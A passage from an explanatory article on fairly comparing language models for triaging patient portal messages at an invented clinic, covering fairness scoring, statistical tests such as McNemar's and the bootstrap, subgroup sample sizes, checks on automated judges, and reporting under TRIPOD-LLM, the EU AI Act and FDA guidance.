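Including a fairness measure doesn't solve the problem if it is the wrong one. B gets the top score for its subgroup gap even though it misses half of the urgent messages from non-native speakers. If the clinic used the worst group's miss rate instead, the scaled scores would be 1 for A, 0.17 for B and 0 for C. With a weight of 0.6 on second-hospital accuracy, C would then narrowly beat B, by 0.647 to 0.643, even though C misses 55% of non-native speakers' urgent messages. At those weights, the model with the highest composite score misses at least half of these messages under either fairness measure.

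Adappanavar and colleagues chose a geometric mean for their fairness score because they believe success on one kind of fairness can't offset failure on another. The mean can still obscure large differences on individual kinds of fairness. On their question about opioids, the untuned Mistral scored higher overall than BioLlama, 0.706 against 0.674, but lower on giving each group the same average probability of opioids, 0.43 against 0.62. A hospital worried about who gets pain relief could reasonably prefer BioLlama despite its lower overall score.

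Averaging over groups can hide even more. Each of their fairness measures adds up the significant differences and divides by the number of comparisons. Suppose a model treated one of 12 groups very differently from the neutral version, with an effect size of 0.6, and treated the other 11 the same as the neutral version. The unfairness in those comparisons would be 0.6/12, or 0.05, which gives a score of 0.95 out of 1.

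Setting a limit for every group makes it harder for a good overall score to hide poor results for one group. If the clinic required that no group's miss rate exceed 30%, only A would pass. Its miss rate for non-native speakers is 25%, though that figure is based on 20 messages. The clinic could then rank the models that meet its limits by expected cost, and publish each group's error cost next to the total. Per urgent message from a non-native speaker, misses cost an average of $2.50 with A, $5.00 with B and $5.50 with C.

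## Running and reporting a fair comparison

A clinic with a sensible rule for combining scores can still pick the wrong model if the scores come from an unfair test or too few cases. It can avoid most of these problems by making its decisions in a fixed order and setting some messages aside until the end.

### From the intended use to the final test

The clinic first decides what the model will do and who will act on its output. Ye and colleagues group medical uses into four levels of autonomy: giving general information, extracting or summarising records, making recommendations about a patient, and preparing actions that a person must approve. They match the tests to the level, checking summaries against the source and recommendations for calibration. Sorting messages belongs to the third level because the label affects how soon a patient gets care.

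Next, before anyone runs a model, the clinic lists the harms and writes down its measures, minimum requirements and error costs. It then divides its labelled messages by date. For the invented clinic, the division might look like this:

| Messages | Use |
|---|---|
| January to June | Fine-tuning A, writing prompts for B and C |
| July | Recalibrating all three and choosing their thresholds |
| August and September | Final test |
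| Second hospital, August and September | Final test of robustness |

Splitting the messages by date tests the models on messages written after those used to build them, as in real use. Some patients will write in both periods, so the clinic should also report results for new patients alone.

Each candidate should get a similar amount of tuning. If one is trained on 2,000 labelled messages and another gets a single hastily written prompt, the test mostly compares the effort spent on each. Effort is hard to equalise exactly because fine-tuning runs and new prompts have no common unit. A workable rule is to give every candidate the same labelled messages and the same staff time, and to record how many versions of each the staff tried.

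The number of versions matters because the best of many attempts looks better than it is. Suppose staff try 20 prompts that are all 93% accurate, each on a different sample of 200 messages. The highest score will average about 96.4% by chance. Using the same 200 messages for every prompt reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Only the score on messages not used for tuning is a fair estimate.

The same applies to recalibration and thresholds. A clinic with too few messages for a separate July set can rotate its data, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did with eight editions of the Spanish exam. They decided which answers a model should leave blank in each edition by estimating its chance of being right from the other seven, so an edition's own results never affected which of its answers were left blank.

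In the final test, every candidate sorts the same messages, and the clinic calculates all the properties from those results. (Small samples inflate expected calibration error, so the candidates' figures should also rest on equal numbers of messages.)

The winning model can then run silently, receiving live messages while staff work as usual without seeing its output. A silent run can reveal slow replies at busy hours or messages that arrive in an unexpected format. Besides the flagged messages, staff have to label a random sample of the unflagged ones to find emergencies that the model missed. The clinic also needs a rule for what happens if the model flags an emergency that staff have overlooked. A silent run can't show whether nurses would act on the flags, so the clinic has to check that after launch.

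When the vendor changes the model, the clinic should repeat the test, running the old and new versions on the same messages if both are available. It should add recent messages each time, because a test set used for many decisions gradually becomes tuning data.

### Is a one-point lead real?

C is 94% accurate and B 93%. Suppose for a moment that the clinic had tested them on two separate random samples of 1,000 messages. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n messages is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for a difference between two independent samples the squared errors add up:

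√(0.93 × 0.07/1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06/1,000) ≈ 0.011

The standard error is 1.1 points, slightly more than C's lead. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a 1.2-point lead for B to a 3.2-point lead for C.

The models in fact sorted the same messages, which allows a more sensitive test. Suppose their results overlapped as follows:

| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 910 | 20 |
| B wrong | 30 | 40 |

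The 950 messages on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the 50 disagreements, which would split about evenly if the models were equally accurate. They split 30 to 20, so

z = (30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) ≈ 1.4

The usual threshold for z is 1.96. By the exact version of the test, equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time, so the clinic has no good evidence that C is more accurate than B. If the models kept disagreeing on 5% of messages, the clinic would need about 3,900 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point lead. If it tested each model on a separate sample, it would need about 9,500 messages per model.

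The evidence on missed emergencies is much stronger, even though it comes from only 100 urgent messages. A missed 20 and C missed 35. If C missed 20 that A caught, and A missed 5 that C caught, z is 3. Under the exact test, a split at least this uneven would have about a 0.4% chance of occurring if the two models were equally likely to miss an emergency. The clinic can therefore be fairly sure that A misses fewer emergencies than C at their current thresholds, but it still can't be sure whether C is more accurate than B.

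Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used McNemar's exact test to compare Gemma-3-27B with its medically tuned version, MedGemma. Gemma led by 2.3 points over 1,552 questions (p = 0.027); a gap at least that large would arise by chance 2.7% of the time. On the 194 questions of the latest exam alone, MedGemma led by one point (p = 0.84). A hospital that used only the latest exam would have no basis for choosing between them.

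McNemar's test works for right and wrong answers, but not for expected calibration error or AUROC. For those, the researchers used a paired bootstrap. They drew 1,552 questions at random from the original 1,552, allowing repeats, and recalculated both models' scores on the new set. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences between the models' scores as the confidence interval. The interval for MedGemma's advantage in calibration error ran from 0.005 to 0.045, and the interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.025 to 0.028. A clinic whose patients often send several messages should redraw patients instead of messages, because one patient's messages tend to resemble one another.

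### Small groups and many comparisons

Each 1,000 messages at the invented clinic include 20 urgent ones from non-native speakers and 80 from other patients. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of urgent messages needed from non-native speakers is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/4] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 4 is there because the other group is four times as large.

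| Miss rate, non-native speakers | Miss rate, other patients | Urgent messages needed from non-native speakers | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | 58 | 2,900 |
| 35% | 25% | 215 | 10,800 |
| 30% | 25% | 806 | 40,300 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires roughly four times as many messages. A small clinic can realistically detect only large gaps, unless it pools data with other clinics or labels extra messages from the smaller group. It should publish a confidence interval with each miss rate. A's miss rate of 25% for non-native speakers has an interval of 11% to 47%, which is too wide to show that A meets a limit of 30% for every group.

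Splitting the results into many groups also makes false findings more likely. Three pairs of models, five measures and four patient groups make 60 comparisons. Even if the models were identical, about three of the 60 would pass a 5% significance test. The chance of at least one false finding would be 95% if the comparisons were independent.

Holm's method corrects for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The Spanish study applied it to six comparisons of how often models reject wrong answers for unsound reasons, but not to its other tests. The third smallest p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.053 and was no longer significant. A clinic can keep the correction small by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the error costs of A and C, and treating surprising results elsewhere as a reason to collect more data.

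### Repeated runs

A model that samples its output can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose C always gets 920 of the 1,000 messages right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 94%, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Averaging five runs would reduce this to about 0.14.

The error from having only 1,000 messages is about 0.75 points, and extra runs don't reduce it. Software that treats five runs on 1,000 messages as one run on 5,000 will report an interval that is much too narrow. After a few runs, the clinic would learn more by labelling new messages.

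The clinic should report the average result across runs, not the best one, and the share of messages whose label changed between runs. If it plans to take a majority vote over five runs, it should test that set-up as a separate candidate and count the cost of all five runs.

### Test questions seen in training

One check for contamination is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its release. The 2025 edition of the Spanish exam took place on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested. The models scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on it than on older editions, so there was no sign that they had memorised the old questions. However, the researchers note that less memorisation can't be distinguished from easier questions using only one new exam.

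A clinic's own messages are much less likely than public exams to have been in a model's training data, but it is still possible. Candidate A's developer may have trained it on messages from the same clinic, and a vendor may keep the messages a hospital sends during a trial, depending on the contract. Testing on messages written after every candidate was released avoids most of this risk.

### Checking an automated judge

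In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) said that using language models to grade other models' output was problematic, and they expected human evaluation to remain the gold standard for some time. Models have improved a lot since then, but those used as judges can still be biased. Ye and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of answers, evening out their length and style, and having people check samples regularly. The evidence for MedHELM's jury on visit notes is weak, which suggests that these checks are necessary.

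Even an unbiased judge shrinks the differences between models. Suppose it detects 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A model whose replies are unsafe 4% of the time gets flags on 8.0% of them, and a model with half that rate gets 6.5%. If clinicians have measured the judge's errors, the clinic can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

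For the first model, this gives (0.080 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4%. The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If the judge wrongly flagged only 3% of the first model's safe replies, perhaps because the same developer made the judge and that model, the model's flag rate would be 6.1%, and it would look safer than a model with half as many unsafe replies. Clinicians should therefore grade a random sample of replies from every candidate, including replies the judge passed, without knowing which model wrote them.

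### What reporting guidelines and the law cover

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems that medical studies should report. These include the model's version and last training date, the prompts and settings, the dates of the oldest and newest text used, and the qualifications of any human graders. Studies of proprietary models should also give the date the researchers ran the model, because the vendor may have changed it since.

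The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but the Act doesn't give a number (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state how well the system performs (European Commission, *Article 13*).

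| Property | TRIPOD-LLM | AI Act, instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results on metrics chosen in advance | Expected level and the metrics used |
| Calibration | Not named, but classification studies must explain their probabilities and thresholds | Not named |
| Subgroup fairness | Patient characteristics and a discussion of fairness, but no explicit item on results by group | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
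| Toxicity | Not named | Not named |
| Robustness | Consistency of outputs, and differences between development and test data where available | Expected level and known circumstances that may affect it |
| Inference cost | Computing time, machines or cost | Computing and hardware needed |

A study can therefore follow TRIPOD-LLM in full without reporting calibration or any results by patient group. The guideline's item on computing needs doesn't apply to studies of models in working clinics, where a buyer would most want that information.

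The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the date now depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices that need an outside safety assessment

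Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also widens the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Hospitals that use AI systems can now rely on this basis where strictly necessary, which could help with subgroup tests.

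It's unclear which date would apply to the invented clinic. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments and chatbots that triage mental health crises, in both cases without making a clinical assessment. A system that sorts routine portal messages may fall outside that category, and one that assesses symptoms may count as a medical device, so the clinic would need legal advice. It also can't yet rely on an official standard for accuracy or robustness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

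The United States has no comparable deadline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but its AI guidance consists of recommendations. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties.

The FDA's main document on AI devices is a January 2025 draft meant to cover design, deployment and maintenance. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA uses the draft to encourage developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias and monitor for drift after launch. An FDA agenda lists the final version among its second-tier priorities, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is on the agency's list for fiscal 2027.

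The FDA's final guidance on model changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will assess them. A hospital could ask to see the plan and use it to decide when to repeat its own test.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI and requested comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the approach, the framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. The paper imposes no duties, so an American hospital that wants calibration or subgroup results should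 require them in its contract with the vendor.

### A compact reporting table

The clinic can report each important result in seven lines. This is an example for A's missed urgent messages, with every detail invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of urgent messages missed: 20%, with 60 false alarms per 1,000 messages |
| Data | 1,000 messages from August and September, 100 of them urgent, labelled by two nurses |
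| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 13% to 29% |
| Worst group | Non-native speakers: 5 of 20 missed, or 25%, with an interval of 11% to 47% |
| Scoring method | Probability of "urgent" from the classification head, flagged at 50% or above |
| Model version | Checkpoint of 30 June, 16-bit precision, tested on 5 October |
| Cost basis | $0.10 per 1,000 messages on the clinic's own server, excluding staff time |
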